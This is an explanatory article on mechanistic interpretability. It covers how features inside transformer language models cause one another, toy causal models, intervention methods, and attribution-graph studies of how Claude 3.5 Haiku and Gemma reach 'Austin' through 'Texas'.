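# How features in a language model cause one another, and how models reach intermediate concepts

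## Features, layers and causal order

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, through many layers of arithmetic, a probability for every possible next piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations in those layers produce the model's behaviour. Much of this work concerns features, which are directions or units inside the model that are active when a particular concept or pattern is present. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and the model answers "Austin", interpretability tools can find an active feature for Texas in the layers between input and output, even though the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Texas is an intermediate concept, which the model may compute on the way from prompt to answer.

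The Texas feature may be a step towards Austin, in which case the model would have answered something else without it. Or it may be a by-product, if the Dallas feature activates the Texas and Austin features separately and no later computation uses Texas. The two cases differ only in which feature causes which, and we need to know how information travels through the network to tell them apart.

### How a transformer computes

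Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called the token's embedding. Each token position has its own residual stream, which starts as this embedding. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and later work has largely adopted this description.

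A standard layer has two parts, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If h is the residual stream on entering the layer, then

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Because every step is an addition, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until some later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly that, reading a piece of information and writing out its negative.

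The MLP works within a single position. It computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each row of W₁ belongs to one hidden unit, an MLP neuron. The neuron measures how far the stream points in its own input direction, passes that number through σ, and adds its output direction to the stream in proportion. Nothing in this calculation refers to any other token.

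Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At position i, a head computes a query vector, and it computes a key vector and a value vector for every position up to and including i. It compares the query with each key and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at position i. For example, a head at the last word of the Dallas question could fetch information that earlier layers had written at the word "Dallas". Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of positions is separate from the content copied from them, so a feature can influence a later one either by being part of what a head copies or by changing where the head copies from.

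After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A last step converts the logits into probabilities.

A researcher can also apply the same output map at an earlier layer. This method, called the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at that layer by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores, as if the model had stopped there. Applying it at every layer gives a sequence of provisional predictions, often vague at first and narrower towards the end. If "Texas" scored highly at layer 15 of a model that finally answers "Austin", that would be only a hint of an intermediate concept. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the format that the output map expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails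 to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, the form in which the model represents a feature can drift from layer to layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the more basic limit that the decoded tokens are at most information that one could recover from the layer. Later layers may not recover it.

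### From neurons to features

Many neurons in an MLP are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with no connection that a person could see. This makes it hard to describe an MLP one neuron at a time, which was the obvious approach and the one researchers took for some time. One can reasonably call a neuron the neuron for blue if it is strongly active at the word "blue", is close to zero elsewhere, and pushes the output towards blue things when someone raises its value. But a researcher who finds a polysemantic neuron active does not know which of its meanings applies, and switching the neuron off disturbs all of them.

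The residual stream has no natural units. If it were rotated, and all the matrices that read from it and write to it were rotated to match, the model would give exactly the same outputs. There is therefore no special reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to have a meaning.

The superposition hypothesis, a popular explanation for polysemantic neurons, holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. There is certainly pressure on models to do this. Elhage and colleagues calculate that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream. A space of a thousand dimensions has only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with existing ones.

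*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case of overlapping features, two features in one dimension. Let the stored number be h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is usually 0 and occasionally positive. When only f₁ is active, h is positive and ReLU(h) returns f₁ exactly. When only f₂ is active, ReLU(−h) returns f₂. The scheme fails when both are active, because they cancel, but this hardly ever happens if both are rare. As the features get rarer, this nonlinear reading recovers nearly all of the variation in both, whereas a linear reading leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained. Features that share space also interfere with one another, which means that a measurement along one feature's direction picks up part of its neighbours.

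Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Shi and colleagues point out that a model could keep all its feature directions at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions do not line up with the neurons. Barez and colleagues cite further work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for each feature to have its own. Some recent studies also find neurons easier to interpret than this account suggests. Still, most researchers concluded that they should look for directions instead of neurons.

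On this view the stream at a given position is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α its strength on the current input, with most of the strengths at zero. The model does not come with a list of the φ's, so researchers have to learn them from data.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to do it. It is a small separate network that takes a vector h from the model, turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and tries to rebuild h from that list. Training minimises

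‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths, and λ sets how much each unit of strength costs. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most strengths at zero, so the autoencoder has to describe every input with a handful of features. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers then collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they share. Autoencoders of this kind have produced millions of features from a single model, many of them far easier to put a name to than a neuron.

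An SAE describes a vector, while a transcoder approximates the computation that produces one. It reads the input of an MLP, computes a few active features, and uses them to approximate the MLP's output. One can then trace what activates a transcoder feature and what that feature adds to the residual stream, without having to analyze polysemantic neurons in between. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) chose a variant of transcoders over SAEs because it let them calculate the direct effect of one feature on another and draw the results as an attribution graph.

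Both tools give only an approximate list of active features. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, though clear and frequent ones tend to recur. A specific feature can also absorb a general one. In their example, a feature for "starts with S" does not activate on the word "short" because a feature for "short" also encodes that the word starts with S. So if the list has no Texas feature, that is only weak evidence that the model does not represent Texas.

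Researchers also disagree somewhat about what counts as a feature. Barez and colleagues require a structure both to predict the presence of a concept and to make a difference to the model's behaviour associated with that concept. Everyday usage is looser and covers whatever an SAE or transcoder has learned. The looser sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether the Texas feature affects the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can fit a verbal description well without being one that the network uses.

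### Why a list of active features does not fix their order

A toy model with three features shows the difficulty precisely. Let D stand for Dallas, T for Texas and A for Austin, each 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Here are two sets of rules.

In the chain, T = D and A = T. Dallas activates Texas, and Texas activates Austin.

In the fork, T = D and A = D. Dallas activates both, and Texas leads nowhere.

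In both models, all three features are 1 when the prompt is about Dallas and 0 otherwise. More prompts can't distinguish the models, because the two sets of rules agree on every input. In both, the features are perfectly correlated, and any tool that reads T out of the stream would score perfectly.

Researchers tell the models apart by intervening. They change an internal value partway through a run, let the computation continue, and observe the effects downstream. Three kinds of intervention are common. Ablation removes a feature by setting it to zero or a neutral value. Steering strengthens or reverses a feature by adding a positive or negative multiple of its direction. A swap replaces one feature with another, such as Texas with California. It allows a more specific prediction than the other two, because the answer should change to a particular new city.

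| Intervention | A in the chain | A in the fork |
|---|---|---|
| None, D = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D = 1, T set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D = 0, T set to 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the Texas feature, or switching it on in a prompt unrelated to Dallas, distinguishes the two models, but removing the Dallas feature does not.

In a real model, Austin may depend on Dallas directly as well as through Texas, perhaps because the model learned an association between the two cities from text that mentions them together. Suppose that T = D as before, but A = 0.7T + 0.3D. When D = 1, A is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. If we set D to 0 and recompute everything downstream, T and A both fall to 0, so removing Dallas has a total effect of 1 on Austin.

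We can split that effect by repeating the run with D at 0 while holding T at its old value of 1. Now A = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, a drop of 0.3. This is the direct effect of Dallas on Austin, the part that does not go through Texas. To measure the rest, we leave D at 1 and set T to 0, the value it would have had without Dallas. Then A = 0.3, and the drop of 0.7 is the mediated effect, the part that passes through Texas. Whether Texas is a step or a by-product can therefore be a matter of degree, and here 70 per cent of Dallas's effect on Austin passes through it.

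The two parts add up to the total because A is a weighted sum. If the rule were A = T × D, so that Austin needed both, removing either the direct contribution of Dallas or its contribution through Texas would lower A by 1, which is also the total effect. The two parts would then add up to twice the total, and the percentages would no longer mean much. This is one reason why Ameisen and colleagues arrange their analysis so that, for a given prompt, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. They do this by holding the attention patterns fixed, which leaves out the influence features have by redirecting attention. Direct effects then correspond to single links between features, and mediated effects to paths of several links.

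Whether an effect is direct depends on which features the analysis includes. The 0.3 effect of Dallas on Austin may run through a feature for large Texan cities that nobody included. If so, adding that feature would show that the effect is mediated.

### What the architecture settles

Part of the causal order in a transformer is known from its architecture, without experiments. Layers act in sequence, so a change at layer 20 cannot affect layer 12 in the same run. Attention also draws only on the current and earlier positions in the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the output of a head at position i as a sum over positions up to i. Influence therefore runs only to later layers, and only to the same or later positions. For example, a feature at the word "Dallas" can affect features at the final word of the question, but those features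 cannot affect it.

Both conditions must hold, so a Texas feature at layer 20 over the word "Dallas" cannot have caused an Austin feature at layer 12 over the final word, even though "Dallas" comes earlier in the sentence. A feature in a late layer can affect earlier layers only by influencing a token the model writes, which then enters the first layer as input at the next position.

The order of layers determines which influences are possible, but not which ones occur. In the fork, the Texas feature may well sit several layers below the Austin feature, where an intermediate step would be, without causing it.

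Concepts are also harder to place in causal order than individual activations. The residual stream carries forward what each layer writes, so a Texas direction that appears at layer 10 may still be there at layer 30, alongside an Austin direction that appeared at layer 15. Texas at layer 10 could have contributed to Austin at layer 15, which could have contributed in turn to a stronger Texas at layer 20. The activations don't form a loop, but it is unclear what it would mean for one concept to come before the other. A feature may also have its effect at a later layer than the one where it first appears. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) notes that attention heads can recover information many layers after it was written at an earlier position.

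### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about which layers features appear in is the easiest to collect, since it needs only a record of which features were active where. It can rule out a proposed causal order but, for the reasons just given, can't establish one. For example, if the Texas feature regularly appeared only in later layers than the Austin feature, the idea that the model reasons through Texas to reach Austin would be hard to defend.

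A researcher can learn more by removing each concept in turn and checking whether the other weakens. In the chain, removing Texas weakens Austin, but removing Austin does not affect Texas. In the fork, neither removal affects the other concept. In a reversed chain, Dallas leads straight to Austin, which then brings up Texas as an association (A = D and T = A), so removing Austin weakens Texas but removing Texas does not affect Austin. If the concepts are two activations at fixed layers, removing the later one cannot affect the earlier one, so that half of the test is uninformative. Both halves are informative when both concepts extend over many layers and the researcher removes each from all of them.

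The usual way to put a number on such an effect is

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the changed value)

where M is some measure of the output, for example the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of a rival answer. Barez and colleagues call the general procedure activation patching. They also describe a finer version, path patching, in which the changed value reaches only one chosen later component while everything else receives the original.

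If removing Texas weakens Austin, then Austin depends on Texas in this prompt, but this doesn't show that Texas carries the influence of Dallas. If the prompt also mentioned Houston, Houston might be what activates the Texas feature. Clamping the suspected mediator tests the whole route at once. The researcher removes Dallas, holds Texas at its original value, and measures Austin. In the chain, A stays at 1, because all of Dallas's influence went through Texas. In the fork, it drops to 0. In the mixed model, it drops to 0.7, so 0.3 is Dallas's direct effect and the rest of its effect goes through Texas.

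The remaining kind of evidence is the depth at which an intervention stops working. Suppose that in the toy model, Dallas is in the stream from the start, layer 5 computes Texas and layer 10 computes Austin. Deleting the Dallas direction at layer 3 prevents both Texas and Austin from forming, in the chain and in the fork. Deleting it at layer 7 has no effect on Austin in the chain, because layer 5 has already used Dallas to add Texas to the stream. In the fork, the same deletion removes Austin, because layer 10 reads Dallas directly. Deleting Texas at layer 7 removes Austin in the chain, but deleting it at layer 11 does not, because Austin has already been computed. So in a chain, interventions on Dallas stop affecting Austin at an earlier depth than interventions on Texas, and the gap between the two depths reflects the order of the steps.

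Such a cut-off marks the last layer at which anything important used the feature at that position. If attention heads copy the Dallas information to the end of the sentence at layer 6, then changes at the word "Dallas" stop mattering after layer 6, even if the model has not yet computed anything about Texas. The cut-off in this case shows the layer at which the information was copied. To find the layer at which the model infers Texas, one has to repeat the test at the final position.

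### Two ways an intervention can mislead

An intervention can put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose that the strength of the Texas direction is 1 in prompts about Texas and 0.4 in all others. The absence of Texas then corresponds to 0.4, so setting the strength to 0 gives later layers a value they never received in training, and their response may have little to do with how they normally work. Steering a feature to five times its usual strength causes the same problem with a value that is too high. Overlap between features makes the problem worse, because a large push along one direction also moves every feature that shares part of it.

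The standard precaution is to take the replacement value from a real run on another prompt. Barez and colleagues describe this as the usual source, with zero and the average value as alternatives. Using a real value helps but cannot fully remove the problem. In the toy model T always equals D, so the combination D = 1, T = 0, which distinguishes the chain from the fork, never occurs naturally. Any test that separates two features that always occur together has to create an unnatural state. A researcher can still keep the change small and check that removing an unrelated feature of similar strength does not have the same effect.

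The other danger is that other components make up for what the ablation took away. Extend the chain with a backup feature B that comes on only when Dallas is present and Texas is missing:

B = D × (1 − T)

A = T + B

In a normal run T is 1, B is 0 and A is 1. If we ablate Texas, B rises to 1 and A stays at 1. We would expect the same result from the fork, even though Austin's support in the undisturbed model came entirely from Texas. Researchers call this kind of compensation the hydra effect, and Barez and colleagues list it among the reasons why even a correctly identified mechanism may not give control over the behaviour. Simple redundancy has a similar result without anything switching on. If A is the larger of T and D, either one alone is enough, so ablating Texas doesn't change A.

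An ablation that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that has an effect. To check for a backup, a researcher can compare the other features before and after the ablation, or hold them at their original values while removing the one under study. In the example, holding B at 0 while setting T to 0 brings A down to 0, which reveals the chain again. But holding B at 0 is another intervention, and D = 1 with both T and B at 0 is another state that the model would not have produced on its own.

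## How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic ran the Dallas test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in October 2024. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether Haiku first infers Texas and then recalls its capital, or has simply memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data. They concluded that Haiku does both at once, using a route through Texas alongside a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

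The researchers built a more interpretable substitute for Haiku and drew an attribution graph of how the substitute's features affect one another on this prompt. They then checked the graph by changing the same features inside Haiku itself. The method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper by Ameisen and colleagues.

### A substitute for the MLP layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates all of them together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ, and y(ℓ) the output of the original MLP there. The CLT computes

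a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each row of the encoder matrix E(ℓ) is the input direction of one feature. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged, so a(ℓ) is a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder matrix D(k→ℓ) holds the directions that features at layer k write at layer ℓ. For example, the approximation ŷ(3) is the sum of the contributions from features at layers 1, 2 and 3.

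Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

This formula makes the same trade-off as a sparse autoencoder between accuracy and few active features, but it sums the error over layers and uses a different penalty. aᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is all of its output directions joined into one vector, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, strengthening an already strong feature barely increases the penalty, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

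The CLT for Haiku has 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues report that about 235 of them are active per token on average, and that the normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude as it passes through the layers, so the model has to keep amplifying information for it to stay readable. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every round of amplification appears as another feature. A cross-layer transcoder can represent all the rounds with a single feature, but its causal steps may differ from those of the original model.

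### Making the substitute exact for one prompt

Replacing a model's MLP layers with the CLT gives the replacement model. It is too inaccurate to use in place of the original because each layer's errors feed into the next. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. With their largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's on only half of these prompts.

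They therefore make a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model once and record its activations. At every layer and position, they add a constant, called an error node, equal to the real MLP output minus the CLT's approximation. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their recorded values. Layer normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size, and they hold these divisors fixed too.

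The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and output of the original model on that prompt. It is built to do so, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve around one point, which is exact at that point but may be far off elsewhere. The benefit is that the threshold inside each feature is now the only nonlinearity, so everything between one feature's output and another's input is a fixed linear map.

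The constants leave some of the model's computation unexplained. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace what caused it, and fixed attention patterns don't show why a head attended to one word and not another.

### From features to edges

The nodes of an attribution graph are the features active at each position, the embeddings of the input tokens, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

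edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) measures how strongly the two are connected. For two features,

w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e(t)

The sum runs over the layers where s writes before t reads. The vector d(s,ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ per unit of strength, e(t) is the input direction of t, and the matrix J(ℓ) adds up all the linear routes from where s writes to where t reads. At each step of a route, the information either stays unchanged in the residual stream or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and by the head's value and output matrices.

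The weight w(s→t) measures only the direct effect of s on t. Effects that pass through a third feature appear in the graph as paths of several edges.

Since all these maps are linear, the input to a feature before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. In the local replacement model, we can therefore calculate exactly what share of a Texas feature's input came from a Dallas feature. Computing the edges takes one backward pass from each target node, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features.

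### A small graph with invented numbers

This example uses a graph with four nodes: features for Dallas, capital and Texas, and the output "Austin". The numbers are invented. The Dallas feature has strength 2, the capital feature has strength 3, and the Texas feature has a threshold of 1.

| Edge | Source strength | Connection w | Edge weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
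| Texas → Austin | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.6 |
| capital → Austin | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Dallas → Austin | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

Texas receives 4 from Dallas, which is above its threshold, so its strength is 4. Austin receives 6 + 3 + 1 = 10.

The edge weights cover direct effects only. To find out how much a node matters through all paths together, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for its target, which gives the shares in the last column. They put these shares into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strengths of all two-step paths, multiplying once more gives the three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

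B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, Dallas has a direct influence of 0.1 on Austin and an influence of 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6 through Texas. There are no longer paths, so the entry in B is 0.7. The influence of Texas on Austin is 0.6 and that of capital is 0.3.

We can check the 0.7 by ablating Dallas. Austin loses the direct contribution of 1 from Dallas and the 6 from Texas, which now has no input. Austin therefore drops from 10 to 3, or by 70 per cent.

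This works neatly only because the ablation was complete. Suppose we instead turn Dallas down from 2 to 0.4. If we scale the edges to match, Texas falls to 0.8 and Austin receives 1.2 + 3 + 0.2 = 4.4. But 0.8 is below the Texas feature's threshold, so Texas switches off and Austin receives 3.2. The graph describes the run that produced it, and its predictions for other runs can be wrong when a feature crosses its threshold. Influence also has no sign. If the edge from capital to Austin were −3, capital would reduce Austin's input but still have an influence of 0.3.

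### Pruning and grouping

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keep the top edges that together make up about 98 per cent of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

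The researchers describe the cut-offs as arbitrary, and in some graphs the choice could matter a great deal. The edges in the invented example score 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A cut-off of 98 per cent keeps all four. A cut-off of 90 per cent deletes the 0.1 edge, which runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the graph looks as if the model relied entirely on Texas.

Pruning also leaves more of the computation unexplained. Completeness measures the share of the input to the nodes, weighted by their influence, that comes from features in the graph rather than from error nodes or deleted nodes. For a prompt about an acronym, the usual cut-off of 80 per cent left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Raising the cut-off to 95 per cent left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

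A pruned graph is still hard to read, partly because many of its features do almost the same thing. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and spellings. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features promote the same later features, so the researchers group them into one supernode. They want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction.

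The edge from one supernode to another is a weighted average. The researchers add up the input each feature in the target group receives from the source group, then average these totals, giving more weight to features that get a larger share of their input from outside the target group. A Texas feature that gets 90 per cent of its input from outside counts nine times as much as one that gets 10 per cent, because the second mostly repeats what other Texas features supply.

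Deciding which features belong together takes judgement. Lindsey and colleagues group features by the text that activates them, by the tokens they promote or by their edges, depending on the mechanism under study. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. To reduce the risk of fitting the groups to the results, they settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

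### The routes through the Dallas graph

The simplified graph for the Dallas prompt contains some features that represent something and others that promote a particular output. For example, the "capital" group responds to that word in the prompt, while the "say a capital" group raises the probability that the next word is the name of a capital city.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the Dallas group activates the Texas group. Separately, the "capital" group activates the "say a capital" group. Texas and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin", which promotes the output. Austin gets support from both groups, whereas Texas alone would fit many words connected with the state and "say a capital" alone would fit any capital.

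The graph also has the shortcut, a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin". It therefore resembles the mixed model from the previous section, in which only part of Dallas's effect passes through Texas. But the graph describes the substitute, and Haiku itself might work differently.

### Inhibiting and swapping groups in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time in Haiku by setting each feature in the group to a negative multiple of its original strength. They then measured the effect on the other groups and on the output.

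| Inhibited group | Groups that fell | Group that stayed largely the same | 
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas, "say Austin" | "say a capital" |
| capital | "say a capital", "say Austin" | Texas |

Haiku named the capitals of other states when its Dallas features were inhibited. When its "say a capital" features were inhibited, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

These results support the claim that the two branches are separate, since an intervention that merely disrupted the model would probably have weakened both. They are weaker evidence on whether Austin depends on Texas, because inhibiting Dallas would lower both Texas and Austin even if Dallas activated each one separately.

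Swapping the Texas features for California ones is a better test of whether the model uses the state to reach the capital. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same layout, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

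The prompt still said Dallas, so a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should have kept answering Austin. Features for a state can evidently determine which capital Haiku names. The swap does not show how much of the support for Austin normally comes through the Texas features, because it suppressed those features and strengthened the California ones, and a strong enough intervention could also override a memorised link.

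Swapping in other places also worked, but places that are not US states needed stronger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism used in the original prompt, which is about a state.

Strong interventions are common in this research. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative values, when setting them to zero should have been enough, and inject new features at well above their usual strength. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. In the acronym case, reversing a group with a single feature had little effect, and they had to set it to −5 times its original strength before the output changed noticeably. Such strong interventions make it more likely that the model ends up in a state it would never reach by itself.

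### Which results the method guarantees

Some of the agreement between the graph and the inhibition experiments follows from how the researchers intervene. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so its effect is easy to count twice. If someone adds the Dallas direction at layer 2 and again at layer 3, the change at layer 2 may already have caused part of the change at layer 3.

To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They choose an intervention layer, calculate what the MLP outputs up to that layer would be with the feature changed, and fix the outputs at those values. The model runs normally only after the intervention layer, except that its attention patterns stay as they were in the undisturbed run.

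Suppose that Dallas is at layer 2, Texas at layer 8 and "say Austin" at layer 20 (also invented numbers), and that the intervention layer is 8. Up to layer 8, the only change is in what the Dallas feature writes. The input to the Texas feature is a sum that includes this contribution, carried over the same linear routes that the researchers used to calculate the edge. If the edge is positive, turning Dallas down must therefore lower Texas.

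For "say Austin", by contrast, Haiku's own layers 9 to 20 respond to the change, and they may contain mechanisms missing from the graph that outweigh the predicted effect. Or the path from Dallas through Texas to "say Austin" may exist in the substitute but not in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues found that the substitute and the original respond less and less alike as a change passes through more layers.

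For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to effects on the model's output. The drop in the Texas features' activity after they inhibited the Dallas features may have been partly or wholly guaranteed, depending on the layers involved, but Haiku's answer of "Sacramento" was not.

An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features at each layer, so a change can affect other features straight away. But it repeatedly converts between activations and features, and the errors build up. Neither technique tests the edge weights very closely. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect. The experiments mostly confirm which groups affect which others, and in what direction.

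### Beyond one prompt

The Dallas prompt is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say their selection is certainly biased towards what their tools can detect. The method failed, for example, on a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, that Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal.

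At first, hardly anyone else could check how general the Dallas result was, because Haiku's internals are not public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that generates attribution graphs for open models, and a website, Neuronpedia, where users can label and share the graphs. Users can also change the value of a feature and see how the output changes. The first models covered were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, both far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

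Training a new CLT is practical for models of this size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For the nine-billion-parameter model, they estimate about 3,800 hours for a CLT with 5 million features.

Labelling the graphs then became the bottleneck. Patel, Zhang and Hu estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) that fully annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours. At that rate, a hundred prompts would take a researcher several weeks, so several groups have tried to automate the work.

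*ADAG* (2026) clusters features by their place in the computation. It compares where two features get their input and what they contribute to, sets negative similarities to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. Because this mean is low if either similarity is low, the method tends not to group features that share a cause but have different effects. For example, two features with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 get a combined score of only 0.18.

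Patel and colleagues use the meanings of the features instead. GPT-5 mini describes each feature based on passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the descriptions, starting with the 50 most influential features. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

Patel and colleagues tried the method on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, using Gemma-2-2B with single-layer transcoders. In 97 of them, the method found a group of features for the intermediate state or country. In two others, the graph contained a suitable feature but the method had not grouped it, and the graph for the last question had no such feature. The labelling model had access to the question and Gemma's three most likely answers, which may have made the intermediate concept easier to spot. However,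 the researchers also intervened on the groups, and the probability of the correct answer fell when they set a group to zero and rose when they doubled it.

That was true even for questions that Gemma got wrong. A model can evidently have the right state active and use it to some extent, but still fail to produce the right capital.

Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups of features with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model was given a summary of a group and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time for the human groups and 81 per cent for automatic groups of roughly similar size. This test measures whether a group is coherent, but not whether the model uses it as a unit. The grouping method ignores the features' layers, positions and edges, and its labels for arithmetic prompts were too coarse to show structure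 that researchers already knew about.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test their groups of features mainly with interventions. To label each feature, they check where it is active in a few additional sentences about the same concepts, then apply fixed rules. One feature, for example, was active on the final "is" of the Dallas prompt and might have been a feature for that word. In the other sentences, it was also active on words such as "the" and "as" just before "capital", so they labelled it "say capital".

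The Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, built with a public cross-layer transcoder, had 1,182 features. The paper's method put 458 of them into eight groups, including Dallas, Texas, Austin and "say Austin", with a completeness of 0.83. A human annotation of the same graph used 21 features in five groups and had a completeness of 0.70.

They then took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each state, and amplified features from the Dallas graph to make Gemma output "Austin". This worked for 40 states with their own groups, 38 with the human groups, and none with random features. A hundred features chosen only for their high influence worked for six. Their own groups needed 97 features per swap, while the human groups needed about 4.

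Birardi and Paulo repeated the experiment with questions about books, products and paintings. In three of the four subjects, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they didn't lead to the intended new answer. This is another reason to trust the Sacramento result more than the inhibition results, since it is easy to make a model abandon an answer.

Swapping the labelled groups produced the intended capital for 73 per cent of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states, counting a pair as a success if any combination of city, state and capital features worked at any of the strengths tried. Combinations that include capital features do not cleanly test the intermediate step, because they act directly on the answer. Swapping only the state features is closest to what Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. At a single fixed strength, this worked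 for 24 per cent of pairs, compared with 44 per cent when state and capital features were swapped together.

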